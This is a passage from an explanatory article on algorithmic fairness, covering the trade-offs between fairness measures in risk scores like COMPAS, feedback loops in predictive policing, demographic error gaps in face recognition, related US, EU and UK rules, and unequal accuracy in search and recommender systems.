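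A score can have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people and still have different false positive rates. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 60 per cent of them, which is 300. These 300 make up 60 per cent of all flags, so the score flags 500 people in total, including 200 who do not reoffend. Since 500 people in the group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 200/500, or 40 per cent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the score flags 180 of them. It flags 300 people in total, including 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 120/700, or about 17 per cent.

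A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score flags the same share of reoffenders in each, but someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. In ProPublica's data, the reoffending rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so a score with predictive parity had to produce at least one unequal error rate.

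Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores with no cut-off. Their three conditions were calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. No method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

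The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate:

p = p × y + (1−p) × x, which rearranges to p × (1−y) = (1−p) × x

For a group with a base rate of 50 per cent, this means that 1−y = x. For a group with a base rate of 30 per cent, 0.3 × (1−y) = 0.7 × x. If x and y are the same in both groups, then 0.3x = 0.7x, which is possible only if x is 0 and y is 1. The score would have to give every harmless person a zero and every reoffender a one. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks by hand.

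### What the arithmetic leaves open

None of this shows that COMPAS was fair, or that a gap as large as Broward County's was unavoidable. A more accurate score would shrink the gap. If PPV rose to 0.9 and FNR fell to 0.1 in both groups of 1,000, the false positive rates would be 10 and about 4 per cent, so the gap would be 6 percentage points instead of 23.

A court could also choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept its flags equally reliable but lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, it would have to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders, compared with 28 per cent in ProPublica's data. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of flags differ a little between groups, for instance by setting different cut-offs. Even a small difference in reliability greatly widens the range of error rates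 a court can choose from.

The base rates are open to doubt because "reoffending" here means rearrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but police catch 80 per cent of the offenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other, perhaps because they patrol its neighbourhoods less. The records will show reoffending rates of 40 and 30 per cent for groups that behave identically. A score calibrated to those records will overstate the relative danger of the more heavily policed group, even though it satisfies predictive parity. Some of the "false positives" will also be people who reoffended without getting caught. Broward County's data are not enough to determine how much of the difference in base rates came from behaviour and how much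 from policing.

### Which measure matters

Before 2016, a critic could call a score biased and a company could call it accurate without either saying exactly what they meant. After the theorems, anyone claiming a disparity had to say which measure they were using. When base rates differ, almost any score will fail some reasonable test, so a critic who points to a failed test also has to argue that this test is the one that matters, which is an ethical question.

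Calibration matters most to the person reading the score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a 7 meant a 60 per cent risk for one group and a 40 per cent risk for the other, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by group. But a calibrated score can still be crude. In the example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, a program could give everyone in the first group a score of 50 per cent and everyone in the second 30 per cent. Each score would be correct on average, yet a court that detained everyone above 40 per cent would lock up the whole first group, including all the people whom a little more information would have cleared.

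The case for equal false positive rates is that people who would not reoffend should not face a higher risk of punishment because they belong to a group in which more people do. In Chouldechova's analysis, if a court gives flagged people a longer penalty than everyone else, the average difference in penalty between people in the two groups who would not reoffend is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If flagged defendants got 30 days in jail and others got none, ProPublica's rates would mean an average of 13.5 days for Black defendants who would not reoffend and 7 days for white defendants who would not.

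The philosopher Robert Long disagrees. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), he argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and objects that researchers had described a "tradeoff" between this measure and calibration without asking whether both capture something important. One reason to doubt the measure is that a person's group can have a lower false positive rate simply because more people are added to it. In the first group of 1,000, 200 of 500 harmless people got a flag. If police now arrest another 500 harmless people from that group, and the score rates all of them low-risk, the false positive rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The 200 people with mistaken flags are no better off, and the police have treated the group worse. A gap in false positive rates is good evidence about whom mistakes harm, but it does not prove that the score treated anyone unfairly.

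Statistical parity, which requires the system to flag the same share of each group, does not depend on who reoffends. Chouldechova considers it suitable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. It appeals more to someone who thinks the records mostly reflect policing, since it is the only one of these measures that doesn't rely on them.

A system can also be judged by its consequences. Suppose one score wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless people in both groups, while another catches just as many reoffenders but wrongly flags 20 per cent in one group and 15 per cent in the other. Requiring equal error rates would favour the first score, although the second would put fewer harmless people from either group in jail. The consequences also depend on how a score is used. Chouldechova notes that federal probation officers use a similar score to decide who gets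 help to stay out of trouble, so in that setting the people the score misses are the ones with cause for complaint.

Flores and colleagues, too, compare risk scores with judges' unaided opinions. They argue that scores could help reduce both imprisonment and racial bias, and that ProPublica's article put this at risk. The comparison is reasonable, but ProPublica's data cannot settle it because they do not show whom Broward's judges would have released without COMPAS. Judging by consequences also requires someone to decide how many days in jail are justified to prevent one burglary, and a policy that does the most good overall may still place most of the burden on one group.

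### What the law measures

American discrimination law draws on several of these ideas. Mayson's Yale Law Journal article *Bias In, Bias Out* groups statistical parity, predictive parity and equal error rates together as measures of disparate impact because they compare a system's outputs. Rules about its inputs, such as a ban on using race, fall under disparate treatment.

In employment cases, courts usually start with something close to statistical parity. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a pass rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's counted as initial evidence of disparate impact. If an employer rejected everyone flagged in the example of two groups of 1,000, it would pass 50 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second. The ratio is 71 per cent, so the employer would have to justify the score. It could then argue that the score predicts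 something relevant to the job, and equal reliability in both groups would help its case. False positive rates have no set role in this procedure. An employer that tried to equalise them by setting a separate cut-off for each race would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact part of this law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. The Justice Department had accused Meta of disparate impact in 2022, but in December 2025 it repealed its rule against disparate impact by organisations it funds, many of them police forces and courts. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private citizens from suing under that rule, so nobody can now use it against a county's risk score. The employment and housing statutes still stand, and workers and tenants can bring their own cases under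 them.

Colorado had gone furthest among the states. Its 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to take steps against discrimination by the systems they use for important decisions, but it never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement that focuses on telling people about automated decisions.

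The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new duties, which begin on 1 January 2027. An organisation must tell people when software materially influences a decision about their education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person can ask to correct false data and have a human reconsider the decision. The act creates no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

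The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* leaves out advertising, product recommendations, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. Its list of covered decisions does not include bail or sentencing, so it would not apply to COMPAS. The law lets people correct wrong facts about themselves, but it does not require anyone to correct a score or prediction. Organisations have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

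Enforcement may be light at first. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's. The California rules, however, apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers.

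The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers tools like COMPAS. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them or their personality traits. Its high-risk category includes other software that helps police assess the risk of reoffending, along with many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The act does not specify whether they must equalise error rates, calibration or anything else. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such uses until as late as 2 December 2027.

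## From 2016: crime prediction, face recognition and who is watched

COMPAS scores people the police have already arrested. Other software affects whom the police watch, by predicting where crimes will happen or by matching a face in a video to a name. Software that sends officers to some neighbourhoods more than others can also change the arrest records that programs like COMPAS learn from.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined this problem using PredPol, a program that many American police departments had bought. PredPol divides a city into squares 500 feet on a side and tells officers each day which ones to patrol. Its makers had published the algorithm, which treats crimes like earthquakes. Each crime raises the expected rate of crime in the same place for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks:

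predicted rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here θ is the number of further crimes that each crime tends to set off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. The formula contains nothing about the residents, and PredPol advertised it as race-neutral. But it can use only past crimes that are in police records.

### Drug records in Oakland

To find out how far those records differ from actual crime, Lum and Isaac chose drug use, an offence for which a large national health survey provides data independent of the police. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California (a list of invented residents that matches the city's demographics), to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of the map.

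Estimated drug users were spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but in 2010 two largely non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. If police had patrolled the squares it flagged, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

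The comparison assumes that people commit drug offences near where they live. Lum defended this assumption in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. About 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. But some of the arrests may reflect complaints about street dealing, which a survey of drug users does not measure. These complaints could explain part of the difference between the two maps, but hardly all of the 200-fold gap.

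### How patrols can confirm themselves

Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers found more crime wherever the software sent them. Each day they added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded in the flagged squares and fed the result back into the algorithm. It predicted increasingly more crime in those squares than in the rest of the city.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this with an urn of coloured balls, a standard model in probability theory. In the example, a town has two districts and one patrol. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball for one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

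Suppose the districts have equal crime, but past records show 55 crimes in A and 45 in B. If the police ignored the draw and always went to the district with more records, they would never visit B again. After another 100 recorded crimes, the count would be 155 to 45, so A's share of the records would have risen from 55 to 77.5 per cent even though both districts had the same amount of crime.

Drawing a ball is a milder rule, because it divides patrols in proportion to the records. The next recorded crime has a 55 per cent chance of being in A, so A's expected share after that crime is

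0.55 × 56/101 + 0.45 × 55/101 = 0.55

The expected share stays at 55 per cent however long the police continue. Chance moves the actual share up or down before it settles, usually between 45 and 65 per cent. It does not tend towards the true figure of 50, because the police collect evidence in the proportions they already believe to be correct.

Small differences in crime make the problem worse. If a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B, B should get 52.4 per cent of the patrols. But with that share, B will produce about 55 per cent of the new records, because it has more patrols and each is slightly more likely to find a crime. Its share of patrols then rises again. Ensign and colleagues proved that B gets all the patrols in the long run.

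Their correction discards some of the crimes that officers found because the software had sent them there. If 55 per cent of patrols go to A, the police ignore a crime they find in A with a probability of 55 per cent, and a crime they find in B with a probability of 45 per cent. When a patrol in either district has the same chance λ of finding a crime, the chances of adding a record on a given day are

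A: 0.55 × λ × 0.45

B: 0.45 × λ × 0.55

These are equal, so the new records no longer favour A, and the old imbalance becomes a smaller share of the total. After 900 more records, the expected count is 505 to 495. Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to the data going into PredPol's algorithm in simulations of Oakland, and its predictions then fluctuated around the correct split. The filter works only if the police visit both districts. If they never go to B, nobody can use the records to estimate how much crime it has, however the records are weighted.

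### Victims' reports and the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's defenders replied that the program learns mainly from crimes that victims report, such as burglaries, and not from arrests. Victims can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports should weaken the loop. The urn model supports this up to a point. In one pair of Oakland districts, the district with more drug crime had 56.7 per cent of the pair's estimated total. If the software learned only from crimes that patrols found, that district would eventually get every patrol. If found and reported crimes counted equally, it would get about 60 per cent of patrols by Ensign and colleagues' formula, which is fairly close to its share of the crime.

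That calculation assumes that victims everywhere are equally likely to report a crime. American victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and an earlier federal study found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. If two districts each have 100 burglaries and residents report 60 in one and 45 in the other, the first district has 57 per cent of the recorded burglaries before police send out any patrols. Lum similarly argued that any police data will contain such differences, and added that the Oakland records included reported crimes as well as arrests.

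The best evidence from real patrols comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop PredPol's algorithm. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 squares to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the squares on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the other days, but the officers did not know who had picked them. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

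The racial mix of arrests barely changed. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 66 per cent of the Black, Latino and white people arrested on the analyst's days and 67 per cent on the algorithm's days. Total arrests across each division did not rise significantly.

Police made about twice as many arrests inside the squares on the algorithm's days as on the analysts' days (326 against 169, adjusted for the number of days). Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's choice of squares, which contained about twice as many crimes. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The racial mix of arrests inside the squares did not change significantly, but the numbers were small enough that the trial could have missed a moderate shift. In Southwest's squares, for example, there were 158 arrests of Black people on the algorithm's days and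 71 on the analysts', with 6 arrests of white people under each.

The trial shows that one program, using a few types of mostly reported crime, did not noticeably change whom the police arrested. The Oakland study concerned drug records, and Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department uses arrests or crimes that leave more to an officer's discretion. They also acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether both software and analysts sent police to the wrong places, because it only compared the two. The trial was not a good test for a feedback loop either. Software days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions and added to the same records, so a loop that built up over months would have affected both. The trial also recorded no stops or searches that ended without an arrest.

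For this reason, PredPol told its customers not to predict drug offences, but some did anyway. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related crime, according to The Markup (2021), an American news organisation that investigates technology.

### Millions of predictions on an open server

The Markup's reporters, working with the technology site Gizmodo, found PredPol's real crime predictions on an unsecured server. They analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, and matched them to census areas of about 600 to 3,000 people. In 32 of the 38 places, the most heavily targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 28, the least targeted areas had a larger share of white residents. One area of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents received 12,187 predictions in under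 two years, or 19 a day, though PredPol said this was partly because the police department had entered too many shifts.

PredPol's chief executive replied that these areas got more patrol squares because their residents reported more crime. The Markup's analysis does not rule this out, because it compared the predictions with population rather than with crime. It shows that the recommended patrols fell unequally, which is not enough to prove unequal scrutiny.

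People also disagree about whether more patrols are a burden. In a 2018 study of Indianapolis led by one of PredPol's founders, the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to narrow the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, and its chief executive told The Markup that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. This is a serious argument, since a patrol that deters a burglar protects nearby residents. But the same patrol may also stop those residents' teenage son, who gets no benefit from it if no burglary was going to happen.

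The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crimes that people later reported. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, a success rate below half a per cent. For burglary the rate was 0.1 per cent. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so most were bound to be wrong.

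This is consistent with the Los Angeles trial, because an algorithm can predict twice as much crime as an analyst and still be wrong nearly every time. The Markup did not test how well officers would have done by guessing. Plainfield's police said they had never used the software to direct patrols, so its errors there probably affected few people. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's earlier questions, 11 had stopped using it. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology firm, hired its engineers but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

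Some police departments predicted who would be involved in crime rather than where it would happen, which exposed the people on their lists to police visits wherever they lived. In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, to warn him against committing further crimes. An analysis had put him on a "heat list" of about 400 people. The Chicago Sun-Times later found that 85 per cent of the people with the highest scores on the city's list were Black men. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people on a similar list, at least a tenth of whom were minors.

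### Guessing a person's sex and recognising a face

Face recognition also picks out individuals, but from a picture instead of a prediction. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that drew most attention to its errors, tested a related technology, programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It ran three commercial programs on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The highest error rate was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. In two existing collections of faces that researchers used to test such programs, 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well overall while doing badly on darker faces.

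Recognising someone is a different task from guessing their sex. A recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, it reports a match. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person, and a false positive is a match between pictures of two different people.

For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, from mugshots, visa and immigration applications and border crossings. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality application photographs, false positives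 were most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. They were also more common for women than for men.

Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that differences in false positive rates come from the training images, and makes it unlikely that some faces are inherently harder to tell apart. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so large gaps are not inevitable.

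NIST keeps testing new algorithms and summarizes the results in a table on its *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated in March 2025. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. The table gives the lowest and highest false match rates among groups defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio between them. The page lists limited data about a group as one possible cause of a high rate. Better photography would not solve this, because false matches occur even in pristine images. False negatives depend much more on the picture, for example on whether the lighting suits dark skin.

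### Small error rates in large databases

A false match rate of 3 in 100,000 sounds negligible, and for unlocking a phone it is. A police search compares one picture with everyone in a database:

expected false matches = number of images × false match rate

At this rate, a single search of 19 million images, roughly the number in Britain's Police National Database, would produce 570 false matches. A real search would produce fewer, since NIST measures the rate between people of the same sex, age group and region, and police can set a stricter threshold. Some programs also search in other ways. But the number of false matches still grows with the size of the database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested live cameras for two police forces in 2023. Computer Weekly reports that, at the recommended setting, the software would falsely match one passer-by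 in 60,000 to a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 to a watchlist of 10,000.

Differences between groups grow in the same way. If a database holds a million images from each of two groups, with false match rates of 1 and 10 in 100,000, a search for a member of the first group will return about 10 wrong people, and a search for a member of the second will return about 100.

Investigators sometimes search without a threshold. The software then always returns a fixed number of the closest faces, say 50. If the culprit is not in the database, all of these candidates are wrong, and avoiding a misidentification depends on the officer who reviews them. Grother and colleagues cite research showing that people vary a lot in their ability to compare faces, and that many do it poorly.

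### Wrongful arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family in January 2020. A face search had matched his old driving-licence photograph to a poor-quality still from a video of a watch theft. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo line-up. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he did not commit. In February 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Again a face search had produced her picture, and the victim had chosen it from a line-up.

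In both cases the software had selected someone who resembled the culprit, which made a witness more likely to identify the same person, so the identification was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams addresses this by forbidding arrests based only on a face search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Most of the publicly known American cases involve Black people. But nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful arrest from these cases, because they came to light through lawsuits and journalism, and defendants don't always learn that the police used face recognition.

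### The Police National Database

British police search custody photographs for matching faces about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). For the test, described in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), NPL reused pictures of 401 people that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 for an earlier test. These people had been recruited from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets. NPL searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. When the right person was in the database and NPL set no match-score threshold, the software ranked that person first 99.9 per cent of the time.

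The differences between groups appeared once NPL applied a threshold on the program's scale from 0 to 1:

| Person in the picture | Wrong candidate returned when the person is not in the database (threshold 0.8) | Right person found when in the database (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The rate of wrong candidates was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. The rate for white people, 0.04 per cent, amounts to about one search in a test of this size, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is much too large to be chance. The people at risk are those whose custody pictures come up by mistake, and they will usually resemble the person the police are looking for.

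At the stricter threshold of 0.9, the software returned no wrong candidates, but it missed more of the right people, especially Black people. Police leaders had adopted a stricter threshold after learning of the bias, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, but forces complained and had it reversed. The change had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. The complaint had merit, because some of the lost matches would have been correct, but the reversal kept a known and unequal risk in place to preserve leads.

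The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match and look for other evidence. It has bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups, planned to begin operational tests in early 2026, and asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the old software dated from 2020 and that its maker had updated it several times since. Improvements in newer algorithms don't help people if the police search with an old one. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

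### Who is on the list

Live face recognition scans everyone who walks past a camera and alerts officers when a face matches a watchlist. Police in Essex, east of London, have used it since August 2024 and made more than 120 arrests. They paused it after a University of Cambridge study found that the software was better at recognising Black men on the watchlist than others on it. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a separate study by the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference when the system's match threshold was 55 or higher. Neither study found that the software falsely matched any group excessively, and in May 2026 the force said it was confident that a threshold of 55 was fair.

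The Cambridge result suggests that a group may be harmed because the software recognises its members more accurately, whereas the usual complaint is that it recognises them less accurately. If a wanted Black man is more likely than a wanted white man to set off an alert, the police are watching him more closely for the same conduct. Innocent passers-by of either race may be treated the same.

Equal error rates in an algorithm don't determine who goes on the watchlist. Essex Police does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, and says that it fills them only from crime data and intelligence, which can reflect earlier patrols. The same applies to custody databases. Suppose two groups each have a million members, and the police hold pictures of 300,000 people from one and 100,000 from the other. If the false match rate per comparison and the number of searches are the same for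 both groups, the first will get three times as many false matches. If the police also search for its members more often, the gap will widen. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 American police departments which found that Black people were more likely than others to be stopped and to be the subject of a face search.

Governments are now extending these searches to people who have never been arrested. In late 2025 the British government was preparing to introduce live cameras nationwide and to let police search passport and immigration records for suspects, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. Searching passport records would spread the risk of a false match more evenly across the population, but searching immigration records would increase it for people born abroad. In the United States, immigration agents began in 2025 to scan people's faces with a phone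 app called Mobile Fortify, which compares them with pictures in federal databases. The agent decides whose face to scan, so even a more accurate app could leave some groups much more likely to be checked than others.

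## From 2018: users who get poorer recommendations

Crime prediction and face recognition can expose a group to more scrutiny. The more common complaint about film, music and search services is that they serve some groups worse than others. Researchers began comparing results for different age groups and genders in 2017 and 2018. Until then, they had mostly judged a recommender by its average accuracy over all users, which can rise while a small group's results get worse.

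Suppose a service has 900 users in one group and 100 in another, and measures the quality of its recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1. If the large group scores 0.40 and the small group 0.20, the mean over all users is 0.38. An engineer then tries a change that raises the large group's score to 0.42 and lowers the small group's to 0.10. The mean rises to 0.388, so the change looks like an improvement, although it has halved the small group's score. An average that gives the two groups equal weight would fall from 0.30 to 0.26.

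### Scoring a ranked list

Many of these studies use a measure called NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a list for putting relevant items near the top:

DCG = sum over positions i of relevance ÷ log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG ÷ DCG of the best possible list

If relevance is either 1 or 0, a relevant film adds 1 to the DCG in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.43 in fourth. Suppose Maya would like two of the films on offer, and the service lists them first and fourth. The DCG is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best list would put them first and second, for a DCG of 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.43/1.63, or 0.88. If the service had listed them third and fourth, the NDCG would have been 0.57.

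Researchers outside a company usually can't ask Maya what she would like, so they run an offline test. They hide part of an old record of her choices, train the recommender on the rest, and count the hidden items as the relevant ones.

### Age and gender on Bing

Some of the best evidence from a working service concerns web search. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) used two weeks of records from Microsoft's Bing, covering 32 million views of results pages by 4 million American users. The records did not directly show whether people were satisfied, so the researchers relied on signs such as whether users rephrased a search or stayed on a page for more than 30 seconds after clicking on it.

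Older users seemed more satisfied than younger ones on all four measures. But older users were also more likely to be looking for a particular website (30 per cent against 13), which is an easy search to answer, while younger users made more of the rare searches that are harder to answer. Older people may also read more slowly, in which case they would stay on a page longer whether or not it helped them.

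Mehrotra and colleagues therefore compared people who had typed the same query, seen the same results and ended up on the same web page. Most of the age gap disappeared in the 1.2 million views that remained. Men and women did about equally well with or without the matching. Comparing pairs of users who had made the same search still showed older users doing slightly better, as did a test on a competitor's data. The researchers suspected that unmeasured differences between age groups explained this better than real differences in satisfaction.

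The matching helps explain the age gap, but it does not show that Bing served young people well. It kept only common searches for particular websites, which tend to go well for everyone. If Bing was failing younger users on rarer questions, the matching would have removed those failures from the data. In their survey of the field, Ekstrand and colleagues conclude that younger users were less satisfied because their searches were harder, and that engineers can use this to decide where to direct their work.

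The audit also left out anyone whose stated age and gender did not match what software predicted from their searches. This removed people who had given false details, but it must also have removed some truthful users whose searches were unusual for their age or gender. A search engine may well serve such users worse than average.

### Films, music and the size of a group

Research on recommenders has mostly used two public sources. MovieLens 1M contains a million ratings by 6,040 people who had joined the film site MovieLens by 2000, and several datasets record what users of the music site Last.FM played. Most users in both are men.

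Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, ran standard algorithms on both sources and found that several were moderately more accurate for the dominant groups. Average accuracy across all users was close to the accuracy for these groups. The best design could also differ between groups. On Last.FM, one algorithm worked better for some age groups when it used the number of times they had played an artist, and better for others when it used only whether they had played the artist.

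Ekstrand and Pera then repeated the experiment with a test designed to reduce the advantage of popular items. Several of the smaller groups, especially age groups, now appeared to get better recommendations than the larger ones. The algorithms and the users had not changed, and the researchers could not say which test was closer to what users experienced.

A fuller study a year later, *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018), found significant differences in NDCG between men and women and, in some of the data, between age groups. The gaps varied in direction and matched the sizes of the groups "sometimes, but not always", so the largest group does not always get the best recommendations.

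The researchers found that differences in how many items users had rated or played did not explain the gaps. But training the algorithms on equal numbers of men and women made the gender gap much smaller, so a good part of it probably came from the mix of people in the training data.

In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) repeated the work with 358,868 Last.FM users and the 6,040 MovieLens users. Recommendations were steadily less useful the older the user was, less useful for women than for men, and more useful for people from countries with many users in the data. But the strongest predictor of how well a recommender served someone was how much that person had used the service.

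This result and the 2018 finding about the number of items can both be true. Heavy users may get better recommendations than light users, and men may still get better recommendations than women who use the service just as much.

Some of the gender gaps also disappeared under other measures. One of these, mean reciprocal rank, depends only on how far down the list the first relevant item appears. If one user's two relevant films are ranked first and second and another's are ranked first and fourth, both get a perfect score of 1, but their NDCGs are 1 and 0.88. A gap that appears under NDCG but not under mean reciprocal rank could therefore mean that both groups quickly find one good film, but one group has to look further for the next. That matters more to someone choosing films for the month than to someone who wants one for tonight.

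The link with usage is also hard to interpret, because low usage can be an effect of poor recommendations as well as a cause. A person who gets poor recommendations in the first week has a reason to use the service less. The software then has less information about this person, so its recommendations are likely to stay poor. If women use a service less because it serves them badly, a study that compares only men and women with equal usage will underestimate the harm.

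### How popular items crowd out the rest

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. It can arise even when the software correctly identifies users with similar tastes. Suppose a film service finds the 20 subscribers most like Maya and ranks films by how many of them have watched each one. Each of the 20 has watched 10 hits and 40 lesser-known films. There are only 20 hits, so each has an average of 10 viewers in the group. The lesser-known viewings are spread over 400 films, so each of these has an average of 2. If every film is close to its average, hits will fill the first 20 places on the list, even though lesser-known films make up 80 per cent of what the group watches.

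Subscribers then watch some of the hits the service shows them. This adds to the hits' viewing figures, so the next version of the model ranks those hits higher still. Lesser-known film-makers and musicians lose audience through the same feedback loop.

Offline tests can make a recommender with popularity bias look accurate. Kowald and Lacic (2022), in *Popularity Bias in CF-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems*, cite research showing that popular films account for more than 80 per cent of the ratings in MovieLens 1M. If researchers hide some of these ratings at random, most of the hidden ratings will be for popular films. A recommender that suggests almost nothing but popular films can then score well, and a company that relies on the test may choose it over one that suits people with less common tastes.

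Abdollahpouri (2020), in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, sorted users by their interest in popular items. Across several algorithms, those who preferred niche items got recommendations that did not match their tastes. Kowald and Lacic found the same pattern in music, films, books and anime. The users with the least interest in popular items got the worst recommendations. These users tended to have long histories, so a lack of data about them cannot be the main reason. The recommender had few other people with similar tastes to learn from.

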